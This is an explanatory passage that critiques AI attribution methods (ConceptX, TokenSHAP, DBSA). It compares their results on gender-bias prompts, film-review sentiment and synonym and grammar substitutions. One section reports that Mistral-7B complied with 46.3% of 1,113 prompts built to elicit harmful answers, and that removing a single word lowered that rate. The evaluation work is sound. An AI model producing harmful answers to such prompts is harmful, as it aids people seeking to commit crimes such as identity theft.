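ConceptX generates one answer per combination and has no equivalent of B and C. If the model samples its answers at random, some of the measured change is noise. Averaging over many combinations reduces this noise, but ConceptX does not estimate how much remains.

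### How it compared with token-level scores

The tests mainly compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, which removes tokens of every kind and also compares whole answers. One test used prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases on all three models, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%.

Part of ConceptX's lead comes from ranking fewer words. In the example, it ranks only the four or so words that carry meaning, while TokenSHAP ranks all eight. A random ranking would therefore put "woman" in the top two about half the time for ConceptX and a quarter of the time for TokenSHAP. TokenSHAP still did worse than chance, so ConceptX was probably better at this task, but by less than the difference in their raw scores.

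In another test, each method picked the word most responsible for a language model's judgement of a film review. The researchers removed that word and measured how much the predicted sentiment changed. A larger change is better.

| How the word was chosen | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-3B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.128 | 0.348 |
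| ConceptX, deleting words | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| ConceptX, neutral words | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.172 | 0.259 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini for the word | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

TokenSHAP did better on two of the four models. The developers suggest that these models give more weight to words like "not" and "no", which ConceptX can miss because it treats them as function words.

The last row shows a problem with the test. GPT-4o mini beat every attribution method even though it chose its words by reading the review, with no information about how the other models processed it. It could do this because a separate classifier, rather than the model being explained, judged the shortened reviews. The test therefore measures whether a word carries the review's sentiment, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

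A third test does run the edited prompts on the model being explained, Mistral-7B. The researchers gave it 1,113 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and 46.3% succeeded. Deleting one word from each prompt lowered the rate to 38.3% when the word was random, 31.2% when TokenSHAP selected it and 24.2% when ConceptX did. Deleting the word that GPT-4o mini identified as most harmful lowered it to 23.3%, and reminding Mistral-7B to answer responsibly lowered it to 22.3%.

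These figures are good evidence that ConceptX finds words whose removal makes the answer safer. They are weaker evidence of why the model complied with the original question. Without "theft", a question about common tactics in identity theft is no longer about a crime, so any model should give a harmless answer.

### What a synonym can show

DBSA replaces words with near-synonyms, so it measures how much the exact wording matters. The paper's medical prompt describes a patient with dyspnea, the medical term for breathlessness. Replacing "dyspnea" with "breathlessness" should leave the advice unchanged, even if the symptom is the main reason for it. A low score would then show that the model handles synonyms well, not that it had ignored the symptom.

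Finding out whether the symptom matters takes a more distant replacement too, such as "headache". The two results need to be read together:

| "Breathlessness" | "Headache" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect | Large effect | The answer depends on the symptom but not on the term for it |
| Small effect | Small effect | The symptom matters little, or other words supply the same information |
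| Large effect | Large effect | The answer depends on the symptom, and possibly on the term as well |
| Large effect | Small effect | Noise, or something peculiar to the first replacement |

The second row could easily apply to this prompt, which goes on to say that the patient probably has congestive heart failure. Changing one symptom may make little difference when the prompt already includes that diagnosis.

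The companion paper comes close to this design. Rauba and colleagues changed details that should not affect advice about heart disease, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as cholesterol. A good model's answers should shift only when the second kind of detail changes. Which model did best depended on the false alarm rate they allowed, with Phi-3 ahead at 1% and Mistral-7B at 5%.

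DBSA's replacements also change the meaning more for some words than for others. In a prompt about insider trading, the list of replacements for "trading" includes "market manipulation", which is a different offence. The paper's definition of sensitivity corrects for this by dividing the effect by the size of the change, but its algorithm omits the division. A word can therefore score high just because GPT-4 found no close synonym for it.

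### What a test of grammar would need

Neither method isolates syntax. ConceptX mostly leaves function words alone, and DBSA replaces them with words or punctuation suggested by GPT-4, such as "exists" for "is", "its" for "his" and a comma for a full stop. "A senior executive exists accused of insider trading" is ungrammatical, so a high score for "is" could come from the grammatical error.

A grammatical counterpart would change the structure but keep the meaning. One of the paper's prompts begins "Company A agrees to pay Company B $10 million". Changing this to "Company A agrees to pay $10 million to Company B" reorders the sentence and adds only the word "to". A control such as "Company A hereby agrees to pay Company B $10 million" also adds one word but keeps the structure. If the reordered prompt changed the answers clearly more than the control did, the model would probably be sensitive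 to the structure itself. Swapping A and B would do the opposite, changing the meaning by reversing who pays but keeping the structure.

Energy distance would detect a grammatical change in the prompt only if the change altered the meaning of the answers. Counting words is a better way to test the grammar of the output. A user could ask a hosted model to continue "The keys to the cabinet" 40 times and count the verbs. If 24 continuations began with "are" and four with "is", the log ratio would be 1.79, the same as in the illustration at the start. Counting works only for common words, because a verb with a probability of 0.0001, like "ticked" in that illustration, would appear about once in 10,000 answers.
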